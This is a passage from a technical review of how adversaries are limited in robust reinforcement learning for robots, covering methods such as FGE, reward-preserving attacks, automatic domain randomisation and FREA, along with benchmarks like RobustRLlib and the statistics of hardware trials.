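The rehearsal buffer is the adversarial part of the method. A second network predicts how likely the current policy is to stay safe under each parameter. After each round, FGE adds the parameter on the list with the lowest prediction to the buffer. Rehearsal episodes draw from all entries in the buffer, old and new. The adversary can choose only parameters that an earlier run has proved feasible.

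The old entries keep training stable. In a small test game used by So and colleagues, the protagonist picks a number π and the adversary a number θ, both between −1 and 1, and the protagonist earns π × θ. Both numbers are 0 at the equilibrium. If each player follows the slope of its own payoff, they circle this point without reaching it. A protagonist that trains on the average of all the adversary's past choices settles at 0.

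The general proof that this scheme converges requires a payoff that is convex for one player and concave for the other, and an adversary that always finds the exact worst case. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, as So and colleagues acknowledge.

### How much FGE gained

The tests covered seven simulated tasks. Besides the falling agent, they included a car sharing a circular track with two others, a one-legged hopper above a gap between two platforms, a two-legged runner on a moving platform, and an aircraft that must stay in a cone-shaped region behind another. Two lunar landers worked from camera images, one with two parameters and one with nine. The comparison methods included domain randomisation, FARR, PAIRED and a version of Pinto and colleagues' adversary that picks θ once per episode. All used PPO and differed in how they chose the training conditions.

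The main metric, coverage gain, is measured only on hard conditions, which are those that domain randomisation failed on in every training run but some other method solved. According to So and colleagues, FGE covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than the best existing method. On the harder tasks, the other methods fell short of FGE by 40% to 90%.

The adversary modelled on Pinto and colleagues' method had the second-best coverage gain in three of the five tasks without camera images, so it did find hard conditions. But it consistently lost more of the easy conditions than any other method, which fits an adversary that isn't restricted to feasible conditions.

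So and colleagues attribute the results of PAIRED and FARR to how these methods estimate the best achievable return. PAIRED relies on a second learner, which at first fails on hard conditions just as the protagonist does. The estimated regret is then zero, as it would be for an impossible condition, so nothing drives either learner to keep training on those conditions. FARR trains each evaluator from scratch on a single condition, but some conditions may be learnable only after practice on easier ones. With a fixed amount of computing, training each evaluator better also means testing fewer conditions. FGE needs no such estimate for a parameter on its list, because a safe run has already shown that the best return is 0.

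"Feasible" has a weaker meaning in these scores than in the theory. A condition counts as feasible here if any tested method, in any training run, kept the robot safe. Suppose a task has 1,000 conditions, domain randomisation solves 900, and the other methods together solve 40 more. If FGE solves 38 of those 40, its coverage gain is 95%. If another 20 conditions are feasible but no method solved them, FGE has covered only 38 of 60, or 63%. This does not change the methods' ranking, because they all share the same denominator, but a score near 100% does not mean that FGE solved nearly all the feasible conditions that domain randomisation missed. The 38 conditions are also less than 4% of the total, so a large coverage gain can accompany a small change in overall safety.

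On the car task, removing the explore distribution cut coverage significantly. Removing the rehearsal buffer instead lost fewer hard conditions but more easy ones, and it made training unstable on the falling agent. Replacing the classifier with a model of the density of safe parameters also lowered coverage. The value of α mattered less. On the car task, 0.75 worked best, but FGE beat the strongest comparison method at every value tried.

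FGE's assumption of a deterministic system is the main obstacle to using it on real robots. If gusts of wind are random and even the best policy survives a certain condition in only 10% of runs, the chance of at least one safe run in 50 attempts is still over 99%. After one safe run, FGE permanently lists the condition as solvable, and the adversary would keep choosing it because it has the lowest predicted safety. So and colleagues suggest requiring safety with a certain probability instead, but that would take many runs per condition, and they leave it to future work.

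### Preserving a share of the return

FGE decides whether a whole episode is solvable. Reward-preserving attacks, a method from January 2026, set a limit at every step. The adversary may perturb the protagonist as long as a policy adapted to the attack could still earn a fixed share of what is at stake. With α now standing for that share, the floor in each state and for each action is

floor = (1 − α) × worst-case value + α × nominal value

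The adversary may not push the achievable return below a floor, which is a weighted average of the nominal and worst-case values, with weight α on the nominal value. The nominal value is the best achievable return from a given point without perturbations. The worst-case value is the best achievable return from that point against the strongest adversary within an outer radius, which the designer sets by hand. If the nominal value is 10, the worst-case value is 2 and α is 0.3, the floor is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. At α = 0 the adversary can use any perturbation within the outer radius, and at α = 1 it can't use any that lowers the achievable return.

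The method's designers use the example of a narrow bridge to argue that the limit should vary by state. A perturbation that is harmless on open ground can make the task unsolvable on the bridge. In an invented example, a robot crosses a field and then a bridge, and the adversary can push it with up to 40 N.

| Shove | Achievable return, field | Achievable return, bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 10 | 10 |
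| 10 N | 9.5 | 7 |
| 20 N | 9 | 2 |
| 30 N | 8.5 | 2 |
| 40 N | 8 | 2 |
| Floor at α = 0.3 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Strongest shove allowed | 20 N | 10 N |

With a fixed radius of 20 N, the adversary would knock the robot off the bridge every time, while a radius of 10 N would barely affect the robot in the field. The floor allows the right amount of force on the bridge, but in the field it forbids a 40 N shove that would still leave the robot 8 of its 10 points. This happens because the floor protects a share of the gap between the best and worst outcomes, however small that gap is, so it restrains the adversary even where nothing serious can happen.

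The outer radius still matters. If the designer doubles it to 80 N and the return in the field keeps falling at the same rate, the worst-case value there drops to 6 and the floor to 7.2, so the adversary may push with up to 56 N. Nothing changes on the bridge, because 20 N was already enough to cause the worst outcome.

A floor on the achievable return also affects what the protagonist learns. Suppose it can choose between the bridge, with a nominal value of 10 and a worst case of 2, and a detour, with a nominal value of 9 and a worst case of 7. If the adversary can lower every value exactly to its floor, the two routes compare as follows.

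| α | Bridge | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | Detour |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 7.6 | Detour |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 8.2 | Detour |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 8.8 | Bridge |

The protagonist takes the bridge, as it would without an adversary, only when α is above 5/6. In the extreme case, the strongest adversary reduces the value of every state and action to the same minimum, and ordinary worst-case training collapses. With a reward-preserving adversary, the lowest value allowed for each state and action is its nominal value scaled down by the same factor and shifted by the same amount, so actions keep their ranking. This prevents the collapse, but the best policy is then the same as without an adversary, with no added caution.

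### Choosing a magnitude at each step

Nobody can calculate these optimal values for a complex robot, so the practical version of the method simplifies the problem by splitting each attack into a direction and a magnitude. An existing attack supplies the direction, for example the change in the sensor readings that most lowers the estimated value of the protagonist's action. The new method chooses only the magnitude η.

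The method trains two networks. The first, a critic, estimates the return after an attack of magnitude η at the current step and reward-preserving attacks from then on. The second estimates returns under attacks of constant magnitude, and these provide the nominal and worst-case values used to set the floor. At each step, the method tries 40 magnitudes up to the outer radius and finds the largest, η*, whose estimated return is still above the floor.

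The other simplification is that the critics estimate the returns of a reference policy, a slightly delayed copy of the protagonist, because the best possible policy is unknown. The critics have to keep learning as the protagonist changes. If they fall behind, the strength of the chosen attacks can drop to zero or jump to the maximum, and the protagonist may lose the robustness it has gained.

The adversary then draws its actual magnitude from an exponential distribution that exceeds η* only 1% of the time. These occasional stronger attacks give the critics training data across the whole range of magnitudes. But most draws are small, and the mean is η*/ln(100), or about 22% of η*.

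The experiments used false observations on HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. Each run started with a trained policy and continued against the adversary for 30 million steps. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Policies trained at a fixed radius were robust near that radius but did much worse against clearly weaker or stronger attacks. Training with radii drawn uniformly at random gave broader robustness. The reward-preserving policy at α = 0.6 did better than the policies trained on random radii at every strength in the main test, and without any attack. With other kinds of attack, a policy trained for one strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength than the reward-preserving policy.

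This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because it comes from one simulated robot and one place of attack. The designers leave perturbed physics to future work. Their method also produces mostly small attacks with a few large ones, which neither a fixed nor a uniformly random radius does, so part of its advantage may come from that mixture and not from adjusting the strength to each state. Training with attack strengths drawn from an exponential distribution, regardless of the state, would separate the two effects.

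### Ranges that widen with success

The idea of making training harder as the policy improves is older. In 2019, a team at OpenAI used automatic domain randomisation to train a robot hand, as *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes. It has no trained adversary. Each simulator parameter has a range, and at the start the range is a single value calibrated on the real hand. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

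1. Pick one parameter and set it to the lower or upper end of its range. Draw all the others at random from theirs.
2. Run the current policy and record its number of successes.
3. When enough results for that end have accumulated, average them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move the end inwards.

Between these tests, the policy trains on random draws from all the ranges. The other parameters vary during a test, unlike in DrEureka's search for workable ranges, so the end of a range moves outwards only if the policy can handle that value in combination with many other changes.

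The policy has a memory, which the OpenAI team considered essential. They expected that once the ranges were wide enough, the network could no longer memorise a solution for each simulator and would have to learn to adapt to the one it was in. Such a policy does not need the friction or mass as inputs, because it can infer them from the results of its first few movements.

The team compared the method with manually chosen ranges on the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target positions. A trial ended after 50 successes in a row, or earlier if the robot hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The team ran each policy for 500 trials in simulation, using the manually chosen ranges, and 10 trials on the real hand.

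| Training | Days | Average successes, simulation | Average successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 13.8 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early snapshot | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, middle snapshot | 4.4 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, late snapshot | 13.8 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest run | Not given | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the hand-chosen ranges and the late snapshot, because both policies trained for the same time with the same settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but the automatic ranges gave five times as many successes on the robot. The hand-chosen ranges were at a disadvantage because the team had tuned them for an earlier version of the hand and simulator and had not retuned them. A policy that had averaged 18.8 successes on the old equipment averaged only 4.0 on the new. This supports automation, because manual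 tuning has to start again whenever the hardware changes.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* also reports an average logarithm of the ranges' widths of −0.881 for the early snapshot and 0.126 for the late one. The typical range had grown by a factor of e^1.007, or about 2.7, in 13 days. In that experiment, policies trained with wider ranges did better on the robot. But the later policies had also trained for longer, and the largest run used more computing power, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from the wider ranges.

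### Crashes that a driver could have avoided

A simulated crash is weak evidence of bad driving if no driver could have avoided it. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) first learns in which situations a crash can be avoided. It then trains an adversary that controls a few nearby cars to create dangerous situations that the tested car could still escape.

The tested car's state is feasible if some way of driving keeps it at a safe distance from the other cars from then on. Let h be −1 while the nearest car is farther away than a chosen distance, and a positive number M when it is closer. The value of a state is

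V(s) = min over driving policies of ( max over time of h )

A state is feasible if V(s) is zero or less. A single policy would reveal only part of the feasible region, so Chen and colleagues collect trajectories from several driving algorithms, both safe and unsafe, and train two networks on them.

The networks have to learn the outcome of the best logged action rather than the average outcome. Suppose that in a certain state half the logged drivers braked, with an outcome of −1, and the other half did not, with an outcome of 5. The average is 2, which would make the state infeasible although braking works. The training loss therefore gives more weight to outcomes below the estimate of V than to those above it. If the ratio is nine to one, the best estimate is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, and the state correctly counts as feasible.

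The adversary then trains with two objectives. While the tested car is in the feasible region and its next state will be too, the adversary earns its usual reward for dangerous behaviour. Otherwise, it has to reduce the danger. The table shows results for the same tested driving policy at simulated intersections in two towns. The infeasible ratio is the share of time the tested car spent outside the learned feasible region.

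| Adversary | Crash rate, first town | Infeasible ratio, first town | Crash rate, second town | Infeasible ratio, second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of the feasible region | 37.5% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Fixed penalty for infeasible states | 11.3% | 34.9% | 24.3% | 45.4% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 27.2% |

FREA's adversary caused far fewer crashes while still producing more near misses than ordinary traffic. The fixed penalty resembles FARR's, but it left the infeasible ratio almost unchanged, possibly because it was too small. A penalty works only if it outweighs what the adversary gains from a crash.

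Ordinary traffic caused almost no crashes, so a low crash rate alone does not show that FREA succeeded. Its aim was to remove unavoidable crashes, and the evidence for that is weaker. In the first town, crashes fell by 87% but the infeasible ratio fell by only an eighth. The adversary may therefore have become gentler in general, and some of the crashes that disappeared may have been avoidable ones that would have exposed a weakness. The learned region is also used both to guide the adversary and to evaluate the result, so an error in it would affect both.

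Chen and colleagues report that the region changes with the training settings, which they attribute mainly to the small amount of logged data. They also note that their adversary tends to break traffic rules, so a designer would need to combine this screening with a model of human driving or a set of rules.

### Reality or training progress

The parameter ranges for the robot hand grew by a factor of 2.7 in 13 days, although the hand and the room around it stayed the same. A limit that follows the current policy therefore measures training progress. The real system affects the limit through the calibrated starting values and the designer's choice of which parameters can vary.

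In the invented cart example, suppose that automatic domain randomisation starts with no push and raises the maximum by 1 N whenever the average return at the maximum reaches 152. A protagonist that braces for the strongest push in the range earns 155 at 9 N and 150 at 10 N, so the range stops growing at 10 N. Pushes in the workshop only reach 8 N, but nothing in the training indicates that the range should stop there. To stop it at 8 N, the designer would have to set the threshold above 160 and no higher than 165, which again requires knowing the 8 N in advance.

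The range can also stop widening too early. If the learning algorithm never teaches the protagonist to withstand more than 6 N, the protagonist falls at 7 N and the range moves back. The same happens when a motor has reached its physical limit, so the range alone doesn't show which is the cause. The method also widens each range outward from its current limits, so it cannot skip a band of conditions where the policy fails, even if the policy could handle the conditions beyond it.

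FGE depends less on the current policy, because a parameter stays on its list even if later policies fail on it. The list grows towards the feasible set from below. Reward-preserving attacks are soundly defined by the best achievable return, but the lagging reference policy makes them depend on training progress. If that policy cannot yet keep its balance on the bridge, its nominal and worst-case values there are almost the same. With almost no gap to protect, the adversary may use nearly its full strength where the protagonist most needs practice under mild attacks.

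An adaptive limit can still be a good way to train. Starting with mild perturbations and adding harder ones avoids the early collapse that a strong adversary can cause, and the robot hand results suggest that ranges well beyond the calibrated values can help. But the limit reached in training is not an estimate of the conditions in deployment.

A designer who has such an estimate can compare it with the adaptive range. If the workshop's pushes reach 8 N and the range stops at 10 N, the policy has a margin, and capping the range at 8 N would recover 10 points per episode. If the range stops at 6 N, the strongest real pushes lie outside it. A few separate policies trained only on 8 N pushes, like FARR's evaluators, can then help show whether the main training or the motor causes the shortfall.

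## How the limits are tested

Most experiments so far compare complete methods. Each method has its own learning algorithm, training time and adversary, so a method's higher score rarely shows that its limit on the adversary was better. To compare two limits directly, a designer would train the same algorithm for the same time under each, then test both policies in conditions that did not depend on either limit.

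### Four measures

Let A be the admissible set, W the realistic set and T a reference set of test conditions. The algorithm learns a policy π₀ without an adversary and a policy π under A. Four measures then describe how good A is:

- Containment is whether A includes the real system, or all of W if conditions vary.
- Excess is the share of A that lies outside W.
- Nominal loss is R(π₀, 0) − R(π, 0), the return that training under A costs in the nominal environment (written as 0).
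- The reference score is the lowest R(π, θ) over all θ in T, where the choice of T is independent of training.

The invented cart, with real pushes of up to 8 N, gives these values:

| Cap on the adversary | Contains all real pushes? | Excess | Nominal loss | Worst return, pushes of 0 to 8 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N | No | 0% | 25 | 17.5 |
| 8 N | Yes | 0% | 40 | 160 |
| 12 N | Yes | 33% | 60 | 140 |
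| 50 N | Yes | 84% | 0 | 20 |

The 50 N cap covers every real push and causes no nominal loss, but the protagonist trained under it falls at any push. The 8 N cap ranks first only on the reference score. The other measures help explain why the other caps do worse.

Checking whether A contains the real robot is hard because nobody knows the robot's true parameters. Designers can record new motions and see whether any simulator in A reproduces them to within sensor error. If none does, A leaves out the real system. If one does, that is weaker evidence that A contains it, since the simulated cart with the wrong mass and no delay matched the half-second trials exactly.

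The share of the adversary's range that is unrealistic depends on the scale used to measure it. If realistic friction runs from 0.5 to 1 and the adversary may choose from 0.1 to 1, that share is 44% on a linear scale and 70% on a logarithmic one. The perturbations the adversary actually uses also matter. Under the 50 N cap, it always pushed with more than 12 N, so every push in training was unrealistic.

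### The choice of test conditions

A policy can outperform others on the set it trained on but do worse than them on another. The next table gives the worst returns of three cart policies on three test sets.

| Pushes in the test | Trained at 5 N | Trained at 8 N | Trained at 12 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 N | 175 | 160 | 140 |
| 0 to 8 N | 17.5 | 160 | 140 |
| 0 to 12 N | 17.5 | 16 | 140 |

Each policy beats the others on the set it was trained on, so the choice of test set determines which policy wins. The reference set should therefore come from measurements or from a specification fixed before training. The coverage scores for FGE only partly met this requirement, because they depended on what the tested methods had solved.

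Infeasible conditions can also distort a worst-case score. If the reference set includes a 15 N trolley bump, every cart policy falls, and the one that never braces scores highest, with 20 points, because it spends no effort. Testers should report such conditions separately. They should also find the worst condition with one batch of episodes and measure its return with another, because the lowest of many noisy averages is often low by chance.

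### Shared benchmarks

With a shared benchmark, the inventors of each method at least don't choose their own test conditions. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRLS* that most methods with a trained adversary differ in how they constrain its choices. Their suite supplies standard constraints for six simulated tasks, with ranges for one, two or three physical parameters. In one task, the mass of a humanoid's torso can vary by a factor of 160. The ranges follow those in earlier papers and are used for both training and evaluation.

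One of those papers, *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022), adapted the method of Pinto and colleagues so that the adversary chose parameters from the same range as in the new method. The two methods then differed mainly in how they optimised the policy. Comparing limits would instead require varying the limit while keeping the learning algorithm fixed.

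*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks and can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment, either at every step or only occasionally. In its "in-training" tests, the disturbance is present during both training and testing, while in its "post-training" tests it appears only after training. If the disturbance is sensor noise, for example, the first kind of test measures how well a robot's algorithm learns under noise, and the second measures how far the robot's skill extends beyond its training.

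On HalfCheetah, Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the state or the action. PPO's performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell faster when the noise appeared only during testing. They tested the robust algorithms only on disturbances that were also present in training, so the experiments don't show how well robust training carries over to disturbances outside the admissible set. Even with that training, one robust algorithm did much worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied. The usual score is the return in the deployment environment, not the worst return over a set of environments.

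### RobustRLlib

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 17 robust algorithms, compared with four in each of these two benchmarks. The 17 include domain randomisation, RAMBO, RAMU, SPiDR, the force adversary of Pinto and colleagues, and an adversary that learns to falsify observations. Some learn online, by practising in a simulator, and others offline, from a fixed log. It also tests six standard algorithms for comparison.

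The tests use 273 perturbation configurations: 220 in a main grid, 44 that isolate one source of disturbance, and 9 in tests built around combined disturbances. The main grid covers 14 of the robust algorithms and all six standard ones on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Each algorithm normally trains on the undisturbed task with its own procedure. Chen and colleagues then freeze the policy and test it for 20 episodes per configuration, with five training runs per algorithm. They convert a return R to a score of

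100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where the two reference returns are fixed for each task. On the walking tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, so a return of 1,607 on Hopper scores 50. The main results are averages of these scores over configurations, so they can hide the rare failures that robust training is supposed to prevent.

Each factor in the grid has four levels of severity. For the three walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the harshest by 0.6 or 1.4. Domain randomisation used only multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1 in training, so three of the four levels lie outside its training range.

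On average, the robust algorithms beat the standard ones at every disturbance level, by 10.3 points at the mildest and 5.1 at the harshest. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew. Part of the robust methods' lead comes from the base algorithms they build on, so Chen and colleagues also compared methods with their own base algorithms where a match was available. Brackets show 95% intervals.

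| Type of robust method | Lead over the six standard algorithms | Lead over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, disturbed physics in training | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Online, changed learning rule or inputs | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Offline, generative model of the future | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |
| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, changed learning rule or inputs | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |

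The generative methods have the largest lead in the first column, but that lead is about three quarters smaller in the second. The second column is the better measure of what robust training adds, though two of its rows include only one method each. Its comparisons are also not fully matched. The observation adversaries trained for about 5 million steps, following their original settings, while their base algorithm, PPO, trained for 2 million. One of them also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which plain PPO lacks.

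The 44 single-source configurations are 22 Hopper settings, each used once for online methods and once for offline methods. Among the online methods, domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics, its stated target, and under delayed execution, which was not part of its training. The observation adversary with memory did best under false observations, its stated target, and under disturbed actions. Among the offline methods, the best performer varied by source. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target does not reliably predict its strengths. The online results support this conclusion only in part, because both leading methods won on their own targets, but a designer could not have predicted their other two wins from what the adversary or the random draws changed in training.

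Combined disturbances did more damage than any single source. The disturbance ranges came from two earlier projects that transferred policies to real robots. The Hopper version changes friction, mass and motor strength, pushes the torso with a force of 119 N, adds noise to the torques and delays each action by one or two steps. With all disturbances active, the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their undisturbed scores. Delay alone lowered the Hopper score by about two thirds. In a task where an arm pushes an object, moving the goal by 25 centimetres lowered the score by about a quarter. These ranges are a better reference than round percentages, but the earlier projects had chosen them for training other robots.

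A comparison of five methods on a simulated humanoid and a robot arm comes closer to isolating the effect of robust training. All five use PPO and the same number of training interactions on each task. The arm had to open a drawer under conditions just outside the training ranges, such as a cabinet with 1.4 times its normal mass after training with at most 1.2 times. Domain randomisation and SPiDR both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, so a score based only on the task would rank them as equal. But SPiDR kept the strain on the joints within a set budget in 84% of episodes, and domain randomisation never did. Domain randomisation was not trained to stay within that budget, so the difference comes more from the training objective than from the range of disturbances.

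In the last experiment, which ran in simulation, Chen and colleagues disturbed a model that controls two robot arms from camera images. Strong blur changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of its normal level, while a change in brightness altered the images seven times as much and barely reduced performance. How much an image changes is therefore a poor guide to harm as well as to realism. For two disturbances, they also had logs from the real machine, which showed an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.02 radians. Both correspond to the second of the four test levels, so the two harsher levels exceed what the logs recorded.

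### Searching for failures of walking robots

Fixed tests can miss failures that a learned adversary finds. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, the 2024 study in which an adversary pushed a simulated four-legged robot, first tested a simple walking controller with a constant push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, the same random pushes at full strength, and short impacts. None of these four standard tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. An adversary with the same force range made it fall every time. A thousand trials without a fall suggest a failure rate below about 0.3% under random pushes, but random pushes may almost never produce the sequence that topples the robot.

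People did not find the weakness easily either. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and three succeeded. The fastest of them took 4 seconds on average, while the adversary took 1.38 seconds, even though the researchers had limited its speed and its view of the robot to make the contest fairer.

The adversary then attacked a much stronger controller, which a team had used in a robot competition in underground terrain. It could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s and the turning rate by up to 0.5 rad/s, falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees, and apply up to 15 N to the feet. No value could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in 0.02 seconds. A further penalty discouraged the adversary's network from jumping between extremes, which real errors rarely do.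 The 3-degree limit is supported by motion capture, which showed errors of almost 3 degrees while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor.

Within these limits, no single kind of attack toppled the robot, but any two kinds together did. The controller would therefore have passed a series of tests that disturbed only one thing at a time.

The team repeated the attack on the real robot without the forces, which they could not reproduce accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality, where the researchers stopped the trial just before it fell. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed up in both. This agreement is good evidence that the simulator did not create the weakness, although the study reports no success rate over repeated hardware trials.

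Next, they trained the controller further, using the learned adversary in 5% of cases and ordinary random disturbances in the rest. New adversaries could not topple it even with errors of up to 5 degrees, in simulation or on the real robot. Without an adversary, its average error in walking speed changed by at most 0.008 m/s on four kinds of terrain. The small share of adversarial training may explain why this change was so small, since the researchers warn that a larger share can make the controller too conservative.

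A failed attack does not prove that a controller is safe, because each adversary tends to settle on one strategy and the method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. The outcome also depends on the adversary's reward, so limits and test scores describe an adversary only in part. In one experiment, an adversary rewarded with the negative of the controller's own reward did not make the robot fall, because that reward mostly measured how well the robot walked.

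*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares a new learned attack with a range of older ones on a simulated four-legged robot. *Keep on Going* (2025) uses smooth learned attacks to train a humanoid. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) searches for many different terrains that make a controller fail, which addresses an adversary's tendency to repeat itself. It also notes that few studies have tried to generate failures for legged robots.

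### Fixed algorithms and real robots

None of these benchmarks varies the limit while keeping everything else the same. RobustRLlib compares PPO without an adversary to PPO with an adversary that can push Hopper's foot with 5 N, but it doesn't test limits of 2 or 10 N. Nie and colleagues varied the training radius on Walker2d, and So and colleagues used the same learning algorithm for every method, but both worked only in simulation. The DrEureka tests on the Go1 came closer to such a comparison, because they compared several sources of parameter ranges under one reward function on a real robot. However, the parameters were drawn at random from those ranges, and the sources might have ranked differently if an adversary had chosen the parameters.

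Even an otherwise sound comparison of limits could mislead if it uses only one algorithm. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that a wide limit may perform worse only because the algorithm handles a strong adversary poorly. A convincing comparison would need to test the limits with several algorithms.

There is little evidence from hardware. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) tested a two-legged robot on an indoor course of about 100 metres, with tiles, wood, glass door frames and narrow corridors. The robot finished in 3.1 minutes with adversarial training and in about 6 without it. Both policies completed the course, so the result shows a difference in speed but not in how often the robot falls. A third policy, trained in a simulator that simplified the leg linkages, did not finish, so simulator accuracy mattered more than adversarial training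 on this course.

Other hardware tests lack a comparison. In the quadcopter flights of Zhai and colleagues, for example, only one learned controller flew. Many tests also have too few trials to measure rare failures. Ten trials without a fall are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. To distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 10%, a team would need about 430 trials per policy, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To distinguish 10% from 40%, it would need about 30. Small hardware tests can therefore identify a limit that ruins a policy, but they can't rank two limits that both work fairly well.
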